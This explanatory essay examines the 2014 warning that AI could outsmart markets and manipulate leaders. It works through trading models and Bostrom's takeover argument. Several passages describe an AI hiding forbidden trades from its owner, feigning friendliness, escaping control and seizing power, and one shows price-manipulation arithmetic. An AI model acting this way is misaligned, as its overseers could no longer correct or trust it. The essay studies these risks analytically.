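# Could AI outsmart financial markets and human leaders? The warning and the evidence

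## The 2014 warning and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do work people use their intelligence for, such as reading, planning, forecasting and arguing. Since about the time of the first computers, people have asked whether machines might one day do that work better than the people who run markets, laboratories and governments. One of the best-known recent statements of this question is a short 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, a Cambridge physicist; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook; and Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, both physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote that one could imagine AI "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders", and developing weapons that humans cannot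 understand.

Hawking, Tegmark and two colleagues (2014) first published the piece in the Huffington Post, and a blog reposted it on 22 April. The British newspaper The Independent ran it on 1 May as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. They begin by warning readers not to let *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas, lead them to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction.

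### The argument of the article

The 2014 warning by four authors, as printed in The Independent, begins with self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and voice assistants on phones, all of which readers could already see. It describes these as symptoms of an investment race that the coming decades will probably make look small. The possible gains it lists include an end to war, disease and poverty. It says success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. For the near term it mentions autonomous weapons, and for the medium term an economy with both great wealth and great dislocation.

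The argument about markets and leaders comes after that, and it begins with physics. No physical law, they write, prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute better than the ones in human brains. This claim is modest and hard to dispute, since brains consist of ordinary matter and there is no obvious reason why evolution should have found the best possible arrangement. But it doesn't establish whether engineers will find a better one, or when. They then write that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, so the change from slightly better than people to vastly better might come suddenly. They mention markets, inventors, leaders and weapons only after this, to illustrate what a machine might do at the end of that process.

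The claims are all about possibility. Hawking and colleagues say that no physical law rules out machines more intelligent than people, that an explosive transition could happen, and that one can imagine the results. They attach no probability to any of this, and no experiment could refute a claim that something is imaginable. Evidence can still show how far machines have come towards each feat and whether anything besides a lack of intelligence prevents it. The four do not explain how a talent for designing machines would carry over to manipulating human leaders, or how either skill would turn into power, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to explain in *Superintelligence* later that year.

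The passage ends by distinguishing the short-term impact of AI, which "depends on who controls it", from the long-term impact, which depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". The short-term question is about AI as a tool with an owner. If a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions) has a program that forecasts prices better than its rivals do, the fund gets richer at their expense, which raises familiar problems of competition and law. The long-term question arises when the owner no longer controls what the machine does. If the same program found that it could make more money through trades the fund had forbidden, and hid them, it would matter much less which fund owned it.

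Both questions are somewhat separate from how skilled a program is. A highly skilled trading program may do exactly what its owner wants, and an unskilled one may run out of control. Hawking and colleagues put the two questions in sequence, but under their argument both could arise at once.

The article ends with an appeal to take AI more seriously. The four thought that humanity was treating AI roughly as if aliens had announced they would arrive in a few decades and people had merely promised to leave the lights on. They saw little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes. A notice that Moss (2014) posted at Cambridge lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to one of the institutes the article names, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and a University of Georgia (2015) newsletter mentions that Tegmark co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. These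 ties do not count against the argument, but they may help explain why the piece reads more like a call for attention than a forecast.

### Good's argument of 1965

As the four acknowledge, the self-improvement step comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), and Good had a first version of his idea by 1959. The famous version is in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* quotes the key paragraph in full.

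Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

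The first improvement follows more or less automatically from the definition, because "all" intellectual activities include machine design, but the explosion does not. Each generation of machines might be harder to improve than the last, and the gains could level off. An editor's note to an earlier essay, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, raises a related doubt. The editor thought that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good machine for a very long time, and that human scientists might get clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language.

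That essay already covers many of the same topics as the 2014 sentence. Good expected explosive progress in science. He thought that properly motivated machines could make "useful political and economic suggestions", and added, apparently as a joke about how people take advice, that the machines should come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He expected even machines with only a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory to transform research and "trading methods", by which he may have meant commerce rather than financial markets. The business press also took up the worry early, when Burck (1964) discussed it for readers of Fortune in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*

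Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and his 1965 paper called it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was also more enthusiastic about the machine than the 2014 article is, since his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. Later quotations sometimes omit his proviso that the machine be docile. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We...*, for example, stops quoting just before it. The line about whether anyone can control AI "at all" in effect restores the proviso. Vernor Vinge, whom the 2014 article credits with the word "singularity" for the explosion, was more pessimistic than Good. In an essay excerpted in The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of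 rabbits.

### How traders and researchers received it

*Are Killer Robots the Next Black Swan?*, published on 30 June 2014 by the financial trade publication ThinkAdvisor, quoted the sentence and then raised a different worry, that finance itself might produce the dangerous AI. The idea came from the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross, through James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. A fund's algorithm that sells whenever another fund sells can contribute to a crash, as Barrat says happened in the "flash crash" of May 2010. A better algorithm would simulate many hypothetical markets to work out how a sale affects everybody else before choosing its move. To do that well, it would need to represent itself as one of the traders, so Barrat saw large financial incentives for self-aware software. The article concedes that nobody knows how to program self-awareness, but Wissner-Gross suggested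 that general intelligence might emerge by accident from many interacting algorithms. Funds do seem to have an incentive to build software that models other traders, but a program can presumably do that without anything like general intelligence.

Some months later, McKenzie wrote in a trading magazine article, *The New Realm of Artificial Intelligence*, that Hawking had raised the possibility of markets running out of control once AI programs took them over. The 2014 text contains no such scenario. Outsmarting a market means predicting prices better than other traders do, and a market may stay orderly even if one trader can do this. McKenzie's examples do show what AI in trading meant at the time. AZFinText, an academic system from the mid-2000s, analysed financial news alongside minute-by-minute share prices and bet on every share it predicted would move by more than 1% in the next 20 minutes.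 Two Sigma, a hedge fund with $23bn, used machine learning as one of its methods. Bradley Wood of GreySpark Partners in London told McKenzie that such technology was neither a "silver bullet" nor a cause for concern. He expected gradual change, mostly in software that monitors bank staff for suspicious behaviour.

That December, the news agency AFP interviewed researchers about a starker remark, Hawking's statement to the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014) reports that they were divided. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said that Hawking had no data to support the idea of technology developing separately from humans. Tony Cohn, at Leeds, did not expect full AI in his lifetime, partly because robots lacked the common sense needed in messy surroundings. Bostrom thought that machines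 would eventually surpass people and that the risks were serious, though not immediate. Mathieu Lafourcade, at Montpellier, pointed out that chess programs already played better than people without being more intelligent. He was right, but the distinction hardly matters for markets, because a program that predicts prices better than anyone else takes the other traders' money whether or not it is intelligent in any wider sense.

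Stuart Armstrong of Oxford noted that people had been predicting since 1956 that AI would arrive within 15 to 25 years, and that none of the predictions had come true. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) recommended distrusting confident claims either that human-level machines are near or that they are far off.

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected more pointedly that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). A machine might give superb answers and never act unless somebody asked it to. This seems a fair objection to the leap from clever machines to uncontrolled ones. It applies much less to the short-term half of the warning, in which people direct the machines,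 and it holds only as long as developers do not build machines to act on their own. They have since built many that do. The warning's call for research proved easier to agree with than its forecast. Within weeks of the BBC interview, dozens of scientists and other experts had joined Hawking in signing a Future of Life Institute letter for "robust and beneficial" AI, as ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* reported.

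### Three meanings of "outsmart"

Much of this disagreement depends on what "outsmart" means. It can mean beating an average person, which is roughly the standard set by the loose definition of "true" AI in AFP's report, a machine that can pass itself off as a human being. It can mean beating the best experts, which is Good's standard. It can also mean beating an institution that pools what many people know. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a similar standard to this last one when they described an intelligence explosion as ending in systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

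Outsmarting an institution is different from outsmarting a person. A government has specialist departments, courts and an opposition looking for mistakes. A market price can reflect more information than any single trader has, because each trader buys or sells on what they know. A machine might therefore forecast better than every individual trader and still find no error in the market price. Conversely, a clerk who overhears news of a merger can briefly beat the market without outsmarting anyone, so a fair test has to give both sides the same information.

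The 2014 sentence compares AI with both institutions ("financial markets") and people ("human researchers" and "human leaders"), though these people mostly work inside institutions.

### The terms

Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy roughly corresponds to the current one between large language models and AI agents. A *large language model*, or *model* for short, is an AI trained on text that answers in text and can use tools if its developers supply them. It might summarise a company's annual report on request. An *AI agent* is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. It might read company reports every morning and place trading orders itself. AZFinText was neither, because trading programs of its kind turn data into orders and do not write text.

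For trading skill the basic split is between exposure and alpha. *Exposure*, or beta, is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a known investment style, which takes no skill at picking investments. *Alpha* is the part that exposure does not explain. In the simplest version, with the market as the only exposure:

return − cash rate = alpha + beta × (market return − cash rate) + luck

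Say cash pays 2%, the market returns 10%, and a fund with a beta of 1.2 returns 13%. Cash and market exposure account for 2 + 1.2 × 8 = 11.6%, which leaves 1.4 points of combined alpha and luck. The fund beat the market by 3 points, but 1.6 of those came from taking more market risk.

*Persuasive effect* is the shift in average agreement with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. If average agreement is 58 among people who talked to a model and 50 among those who didn't, the effect is 8 percentage points. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

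With these terms it is possible to write down what someone would have to observe in each case.

| | Beats an average person | Beats the best experts | Beats the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Earns more than ordinary private investors over the same period, at the same exposure | Earns higher alpha after costs than leading fund managers | Earns positive alpha after costs for years, on sums large enough to move prices |
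| Research | Answers questions with known answers better than educated non-specialists | Produces work on an open problem that specialists, judging blind, prefer to that of leaders in the field | Chooses its own problems and makes discoveries that others can reproduce, faster than the field's laboratories together |
| Politics | Has a larger persuasive effect than ordinary people with the same time and topic | Has a larger persuasive effect than professional campaigners, or gets better terms than experienced negotiators | Changes a policy or an election result that would otherwise have gone the other way, despite rivals, press and officials |

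The right-hand column is much harder to fill than the others, in markets mainly because of luck. Suppose a trader has a true alpha of 3% a year, and luck moves the yearly result with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Over T years the uncertainty in the average is 15/√T, so the alpha reaches twice that uncertainty only when T = (2 × 15 / 3)², which is 100 years. If the standard deviation is only 6 points, it takes 16 years. Choosing the best record out of many also selects partly for luck.

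The difficulty in research is dividing credit between people and machines. A long time horizon is evidence that a model can complete long tasks, but testing this requires tasks whose results can be marked reliably, and the hard part of invention is often choosing a question that nobody yet knows how to mark. If people choose the problem, discard the failed attempts and check the proof, the discovery belongs to both them and the machine.

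An experimenter can randomly assign a thousand members of the public to talk to a model or not, but a cabinet's decision has no control group, because there is only one cabinet and nobody can rerun its decision without the model's advice. Manipulating, the word Hawking and colleagues chose, also differs from persuading. Measures of persuasive effect count sound arguments and lies alike, so a study that records only whether a minister changed her mind cannot distinguish one who did so for a good reason, such as a correct figure from the model, from one whom the model deceived.

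## How much a smarter trader can take from a market: the theory

Between 1970 and the early 1990s, economists worked out most of the theory of whether any trader can beat the market for long. In their models, a trader's profit depends on skill, on who takes the other side of the trade, and on how many rivals have the same information.

### Efficient prices and the cost of information

In *Efficient Capital Markets*, the Chicago economist Eugene Fama (1970) called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama efficient markets and the Nobel Prize* explains that competition brings this about. If a new report implies that a $50 share is worth $52, traders who understand the report buy until the price reaches $52. After that, the report no longer helps anyone choose investments, however well they understand it.

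Fama sorted the tests of this *efficient market hypothesis* by the information that prices are supposed to reflect: past prices (the weak form), everything public (the semi-strong form), or private knowledge as well (the strong form). A program that studies only price charts can earn abnormal profits only if the weak form fails. One that reads company reports and news can do so only if the semi-strong form fails, and this case matters most for large language models. Fama found no important evidence against the weak or semi-strong form and only limited evidence against the strong form. Even so, he called the full hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true.

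He also allowed for the kind of trader that Hawking and his colleagues imagined. He wrote that investors can disagree about what information means without making a market inefficient, unless some of them can "consistently make better evaluations of available information than are implicit in market prices". A superhuman analyst would be such an investor, and tests on the investors of the 1960s can't rule out that a machine will someday be one.

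Two decades later, in a sequel also titled *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) called the strict version "surely false" because information and trading cost money. He found a weaker version more sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earns. He thought a more serious problem was that nobody can test whether prices are right without a theory of what the right price is, so every test of efficiency also tests that theory. If a program beats the market by buying shares when dividends are high relative to prices, it may have found a mistake in those prices, or it may be collecting the reward that investors demand for holding shares in bad times. Fama reviewed estimates that as much as 40% of the variation in returns over two to ten years was predictable, and economists were still arguing about which explanation was right.

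Costly information also prevents markets from being fully efficient. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) points out that if prices already reflected everything, nobody could earn back the money they spent on research, so nobody would do any. But then prices would reflect no research, and doing some would be profitable again. The market has to settle in between, at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are wrong by just enough to pay for the work of correcting them.

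In their model, traders who pay a cost c learn part of a share's future return, and the others can only watch the price. Random changes in the supply of shares stop the watchers from working out everything that the informed traders know. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks, until both choices are equally attractive. At that point the price still hides this fraction of what traders could learn, measured as variance:

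hidden fraction = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the part of the return that traders can learn, divided by the variance of the part that nobody can. With n = 1 and ac = 0.05, the price leaves out 10.5% of what traders can learn. If AI halved the cost of research, that share would fall to 5.1%. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because more noise makes research more rewarding, so more traders do it, and their research exactly offsets the added noise.

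Cheap research therefore improves prices, but the traders who pay for it end up no better off than those who don't. A trader whose research costs fell while everyone else's stayed the same would presumably keep the difference until rivals caught up. In the model, when information is nearly perfect, informed traders act on it so forcefully that others can infer it from the price. The proportion of traders who pay for information then falls towards zero, as does the amount of trading. Grossman and Stiglitz said they were trying to redefine the idea of efficient markets, "not destroy it".

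### A single trader who knows the true value

Every trader in that model is too small to move the price, but a successful AI with a lot of capital would move it. Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) gives the standard model of a trader who does. Kyle calls this trader an insider, but the mathematics is the same whether the knowledge comes from a leak or from better analysis.

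The simplest version has one auction for one company's shares. The informed trader knows exactly what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the value, such as needing cash. Market makers are dealers who set the price and take the other side of whatever orders arrive. They see only the total of all orders, so they cannot tell an informed purchase from a random one. Competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of the value given that total, and on average they make no profit.

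Let s be the standard deviation, in dollars, of the share's value around the public estimate, and let u be the standard deviation, in shares, of the noise traders' total order. Kyle looked for an equilibrium in which each extra share ordered moves the price by a fixed amount, λ (lambda).

1. If a share is worth g dollars more than the public estimate and the informed trader buys x shares, the price rises by λx on average, so the expected profit is x(g − λx). That is largest at x = g/(2λ), where the purchase has closed half the gap between price and value.
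2. The market makers expect the informed trader to do this. Their best estimate of the value moves with the total order by the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the order, so λ = (s²/2λ) / (s²/4λ² + u²).
3. Solving for λ gives a price impact of s/(2u) per share. The informed trader's average profit is s²/(4λ), which equals su/2.

*Informed Trading model with quantum walks* (2026) repeats the derivation in modern notation. Kyle proved that no other linear equilibrium exists, and *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) gives a proof that no non-linear one exists either, so the model gives only one prediction for price impact.

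If s = $2 and u = 100,000 shares, every 1,000 shares ordered move the price by one cent. When a share is worth $2 more than the public estimate, the trader buys 100,000 shares, which pushes the price up by $1, and makes the remaining $1 on each share, for a profit of $100,000. Buying 200,000 would push the price to the true value and earn nothing. With a gap of $4, the best order is 200,000 shares and the profit is $400,000. With no gap, there is no profit. The average profit over all possible gaps is su/2, or $100,000.

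More intelligence could not raise that figure in the model, because the trader already knows the true value. By the same algebra, a trader with an imperfect forecast earns su/2 multiplied by the correlation between the forecast and the true value, so a correlation of 0.1 earns $10,000 per auction and 0.2 earns $20,000.

All of this money comes from the noise traders. If they trade twice as much, the informed trader's profit doubles and the price is no less accurate, because the informed trader also trades twice as much. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, describes the same transfer in a related model where dealers quote separate prices for buying and selling. The dealers lose money to informed traders and recover it from everyone else. Vives also mentions a version by Dow in which people who expect trading to be expensive trade less, and the gap between the two quoted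 prices is then wide. A machine that took far more out of a market than earlier traders did might likewise cause other people to trade less, which would leave less money for it to take.

When Kyle lets trading continue throughout the day, the informed trader can split the purchase into many small orders and hide them among the noise. This doubles the expected profit to su, or $200,000 in the example. By the close, the price has reached the true value and the trader's advantage is gone.

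### Ten traders who know the same thing

Kyle's informed trader has no rivals, whereas the developer of a model may sell access to thousands of customers at once. Suppose that N traders all know the true value and each chooses the best order given what the others do. A lone trader holds back because each extra share raises the price of all the shares in the order. One of ten equal traders bears only a tenth of that cost, since most of the shares that become dearer belong to rivals, and so has less reason to hold back. Together they close N/(N + 1) of the gap, and Kyle's two conditions become:

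price impact per share = s√N / ((N + 1)u)

total profit = su√N / (N + 1)

With s = $2 and u = 100,000 as before:

| Informed traders | Part of the gap closed | Total profit | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $94,300 | $47,100 |
| 10 | 91% | $57,500 | $5,750 |
| 100 | 99% | $19,800 | $198 |

When informed traders compete, their combined profit falls and the noise traders' losses fall by the same amount, because the market makers still break even on average. A lone trader whose forecasts have a correlation of only 0.1 with the true value makes $10,000, more than each of ten traders with perfect knowledge makes when they compete with one another.

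Repeated trading makes the competition fiercer. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, extended Kyle's model to several equally informed traders over many auctions and found that the traders reveal most of what they know very quickly. As the time between auctions approaches zero, they reveal all of it at once. Frequent trading therefore leaves them little or no profit, although it doubles the profit of an informed trader with no rivals.

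The ten traders could do better by coordinating. If they split the order that a single trader would place, they would make $10,000 each instead of $5,750. But this agreement is fragile. If the other nine keep to it and the market makers set prices as before, a trader who cheats does best by buying five and a half times the agreed share. The cheat then makes about $30,000, and the others drop to $5,500 each. Traders who meet every day can punish cheating by abandoning the agreement. Experiments can test whether trading programs learn this restraint by themselves. Copies of one model might find it easier than human rivals would, since a copy deciding whether to buy more can expect the others to reason the same way.

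The traders also keep their edge if they know different things. Suppose the share's value is the sum of ten independent parts of equal size, and each trader knows one of them. No trader can predict another's order, so each behaves like a monopolist over one part. The total profit goes back to $100,000, or $10,000 each, without any agreement between them. Real traders presumably fall somewhere between the two cases. *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders* (2026) analyzes traders whose information partly overlaps, and includes a proof that an equilibrium exists over any number of trading rounds. This suggests that an investor may gain more from an AI model nobody else uses than from a better one that everybody uses.

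### How large a trade can usefully be

In Kyle's model an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. Real prices respond less steeply. Researchers who study large orders, which traders usually split into many small ones, find that impact grows roughly with the square root of size:

impact = c × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Daily volatility is the standard deviation of the share's daily price change, and c is a constant near 1. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo exchange, lists earlier estimates of the exponent, which would be 0.5 for an exact square root. The estimate was 0.47 for nearly seven million large US orders from 2007 to 2009, and 0.6 for a much smaller set from 2001 to 2003. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) ranks the rule among the most robust regularities of the last 30 years.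 Its Tokyo data, which identify individual traders, suggest that the rule arises mechanically from how markets absorb orders. If that is right, a trader gets a worse price on a larger order whether or not the order reveals any information.

The constant c is less certain than the square-root shape. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the rule on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found that a square root fits clearly better than a straight line. It estimated c at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. Vasaikar, an independent researcher, had to reconstruct the large orders from anonymous trades, which may partly explain the gap between the two figures.

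Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2%, $1bn of it trades each day, and a program correctly forecasts that its price will rise by 0.4%. Take c as 0.69, and assume for simplicity that the program pays the full impact on the whole order. This somewhat overstates the cost, because the first shares are cheaper.

| Order | Part of the day's volume | Price impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 1% | 0.14% | $26,000 |
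| $37m | 3.7% | 0.27% | $50,000 |
| $84m | 8.4% | 0.40% | about zero |
| $100m | 10% | 0.44% | −$36,000 |

The forecast is equally good in every row. Its value to the trader grows in proportion to the order, but the cost of trading grows as the order to the power of 1.5, so beyond some size a larger order reduces the profit. Here the best order is about $37m, and a fund with $10bn to invest can make no more from this forecast than a fund with $37m. With c at 0.34, the best order would be much larger, at about $154m, and the profit would be about $205,000, but there would still be a limit to what a trader could make from the forecast.

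Under this rule, if the program could find gaps of 0.8% instead of 0.4%, its best order would be four times as large and its profit eight times as large. The gain from better forecasting is much smaller under Kyle's formula, because his market makers know how well informed the trader is and raise the price impact to match. The square-root formula takes market conditions as given, so it is probably the better guide for a trader who is a small part of the market, while Kyle's is probably better once the trader is so successful that dealers start to protect themselves.

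The maximum size also applies to each opportunity separately, so a program that found 100 unrelated gaps of 0.4% every trading day, in shares like this one, would make about $1.25bn a year. A machine that can read everything published about every company seems to have most to gain from finding many such gaps. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument gives some reason to doubt that so many would stay open once others could run similar machines.

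### Profits from outside the models

These limits apply to a trader who knows more than others about a value that is already settled, and who trades under the same rules as everyone else. An AI might make money in ways that break one of those assumptions.

Being faster doesn't help a trader in Kyle's auction, because everyone orders at the same moment and the dealers set the price afterwards. Kyle noted that if dealers had to honour prices they had quoted in advance, the informed trader would want to buy unlimited amounts. Real exchanges work partly this way, but dealers offer only a limited quantity at each price. If a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at $50.00 when news arrives that makes each share worth $50.10, the first buyer makes $100, even if that buyer understands the news no better than anyone else.

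A fast program might also see other people's orders before placing its own. *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders* cites a 1994 model by Rochet and Vila in which the informed trader observes the current price before ordering. If Kyle's informed trader can see the noise traders' orders in the example above, he makes $125,000 on average as long as the market makers don't notice. Once they do, they double how far each order moves the price, and his average profit falls back to $100,000.

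In Kyle's model, a trader cannot profit by buying to push the price up and then selling, because the sales push it down just as far. This protection depends on price impact, the amount by which an order moves the price. Kyle showed that if orders ever moved the price less later in the day, a trader could push the price up early, sell later, and make unlimited profits. *Price Impact* (2009) cites a result by Huberman and Stanzl that if impact is permanent, it must be proportional to order size to prevent this sort of manipulation. Suppose instead that each order permanently moved the price by the square root of its size. A trader buys nine lots of 1,000 shares one at a time, and each purchase raises the price by a cent. The lots cost between one and nine cents a share more than the starting price, or $450 extra in all. When the trader sells all nine together, the price falls by only three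 cents, to six cents above the start. The sale brings in $540 extra, so the trader makes $90 without knowing anything about the shares' value.

Nobody can run this scheme all day in a real market, partly because the impact of each small order wears off over time, as the Tokyo data in *The "double" square-root law* show. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) describes Kyle's model as a good starting point that does not predict real price impact well. The model's protection against manipulation may be no more reliable. A program might look for the times and places where that protection fails, or for other programs that react predictably to price moves, like the funds in Barrat's account of the flash crash that sell whenever another fund sells.

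A machine could also create information, for example by testing a company's product and finding a fault. Rivals could not learn of the fault by reading the same documents, so the machine would avoid the competition that ruined the ten identical traders. It could also spread false information. In Kyle's formula, rumours that made noise traders trade twice as much would double the informed trader's profit, even if the rumours did not push them towards buying or selling.

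The largest gap in the theory is that the trader cannot change the value of the share, which Kyle fixes before trading begins. If a trader could cause an event that cut the value by $20, and market makers priced as in the example, the best plan would be to sell a million borrowed shares first and buy them back after the event. The sales would push the price down by $10, the event would take off another $10, and the trader would make $10m, a hundred times the average profit from perfect knowledge. Market makers who suspected that such traders existed would move the price more in response to each order, which would reduce the gain. The trader would need a way to cause the event, such as breaking into the company's computers or persuading a minister to ban its main product, but would not need to be good at forecasting.

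## From superior skill to power: the argument and its critics

The example of the banned product shows that influence over people can be worth more in a market than skill at trading. People who fear losing control of AI argue more generally that skill in one field helps an AI gain money, ability or influence in others.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known version is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group on the book, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world:

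- intelligence amplification, to improve its own intelligence
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, to create weapons, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, to make money it can spend on taking over

Outsmarting financial markets would be a form of economic productivity, and out-manipulating leaders would be social manipulation. Out-inventing researchers would be technology research, or intelligence amplification if the research is about AI. Hawking and his colleagues did not mention hacking or strategizing.

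An AI would not need all six skills at the start. Bostrom argues that one strong skill can produce others, so an AI that was good at AI research could build its own social skills. In the scenario the summary describes, researchers first build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of the work of improving itself, which leads to Good's intelligence explosion. Next it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from human control if it has to. Finally it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people first so that they can't resist.

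Bostrom calls a skill "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A program that earned more than any hedge fund would fall far short of this. The high standard makes his conclusion easier to accept, since an AI that could out-plan and out-persuade everyone else put together would probably get its way. But by the same standard, evidence that an AI beats individual experts does not show that it has a superpower.

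### The argument step by step

The argument from better performance in the three fields to loss of human control has roughly six steps:

1. An AI earns far more than it costs to run, for instance by trading.
2. The AI, or whoever directs it, spends the money on computing power and on helpers, human or artificial.
3. The AI does research that makes it more capable, including at further AI research.
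4. It persuades the people who could stop it to help, or at least not to interfere.
5. It stays ahead for long enough that nobody can take the power back.
6. It uses that power in ways that people do not want and can no longer prevent.

Members of the reading group argued about the first two steps. One feared that a trading AI could gather trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on hiring people to research more general AI, leading to an intelligence explosion. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let one trader dominate them so completely. The theory of trading gives another reason for doubt, because people who lose heavily to an informed trader might stop trading. But an AI may need much less than trillions. A billion dollars a year would pay for a lot of computers and staff, and nobody would close an exchange over that amount.

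The third step depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose that a first round of self-improvement makes an AI 10% better, and that each later round adds a fixed multiple, r, of the previous gain. The total gain never exceeds 20% if r is 0.5, or 100% if r is 0.9. If r is 1.1, the total reaches about 570% after 20 rounds and keeps growing without limit. The early rounds would look much the same whether r was just below 1 or just above it.

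People who know the technology well disagree about whether AI could surpass human abilities. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, answers that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. He regards self-improvement as a "rhetorical crutch" that lets AI companies skip the missing technical ideas. He is right that the companies have not said what these ideas are, but developers would not need to know them in advance if a model became good enough at research to find them.

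The fourth step is about persuasion, which money makes easier. An AI that can pay people or offer them a share of the profits does not have to persuade them to act against their interests. The fifth step needs a lead that lasts. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that if the argument about self-improvement is correct, the first country to cross the threshold might gain a durable advantage in global power. But if several developers crossed it within weeks of each other, they might be able to keep one another in check.

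The sixth step turns power into loss of control. If an AI had all the other advantages but still obeyed its owners, it would raise only the 2014 article's short-term question of who controls it.

### Does intelligence bring power?

All of this assumes that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom's main evidence is that humans dominate other animals because of what he considers a fairly small improvement in their brains. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans and had no such effect. Bostrom expected a supercomputer to compare to people as a person compares to a mouse, but Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse.

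Some members of the reading group also pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had about the same brains as people today, and that most of the difference in power since then comes from accumulated knowledge, such as writing and agriculture. This counts against the idea that raw intelligence is enough to gain power. But it may be less comforting than it sounds, because today's models start from a huge stock of written human knowledge, and developers can copy what one model learns to all the others.

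*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses three different ideas of intelligence in *Superintelligence*. One is the ability to do most of the mental tasks people can do, and another is a quantity measurable on a single scale. A model might pass every test of those mental tasks without having more of some single quantity that also gives it power over people.

By 2026 some writers thought they could already see the gap between intelligence and power. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* argues that machines smarter than people have already arrived and that daily life has hardly changed. The essay mentions two explanations. One is that bottlenecks such as governance delay the effects, which may still come. The other is that intelligence has diminishing returns, in which case even much smarter machines would make less difference than Bostrom expected. Both explanations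 predict little change at first, so a year or two of little change doesn't show which is right.

### Three ways to lose control

**One AI seizes power.** This is Bostrom's scenario, and it needs nearly every step above, plus an AI that pursues a goal its owners did not intend and hides this from them. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That may be true of the models themselves, but an AI agent does not need motives of its own to seek power. If its owner tells it to make as much money as possible, more computing power and less supervision would both help it do so.

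*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. The report is about systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, according to a summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*.

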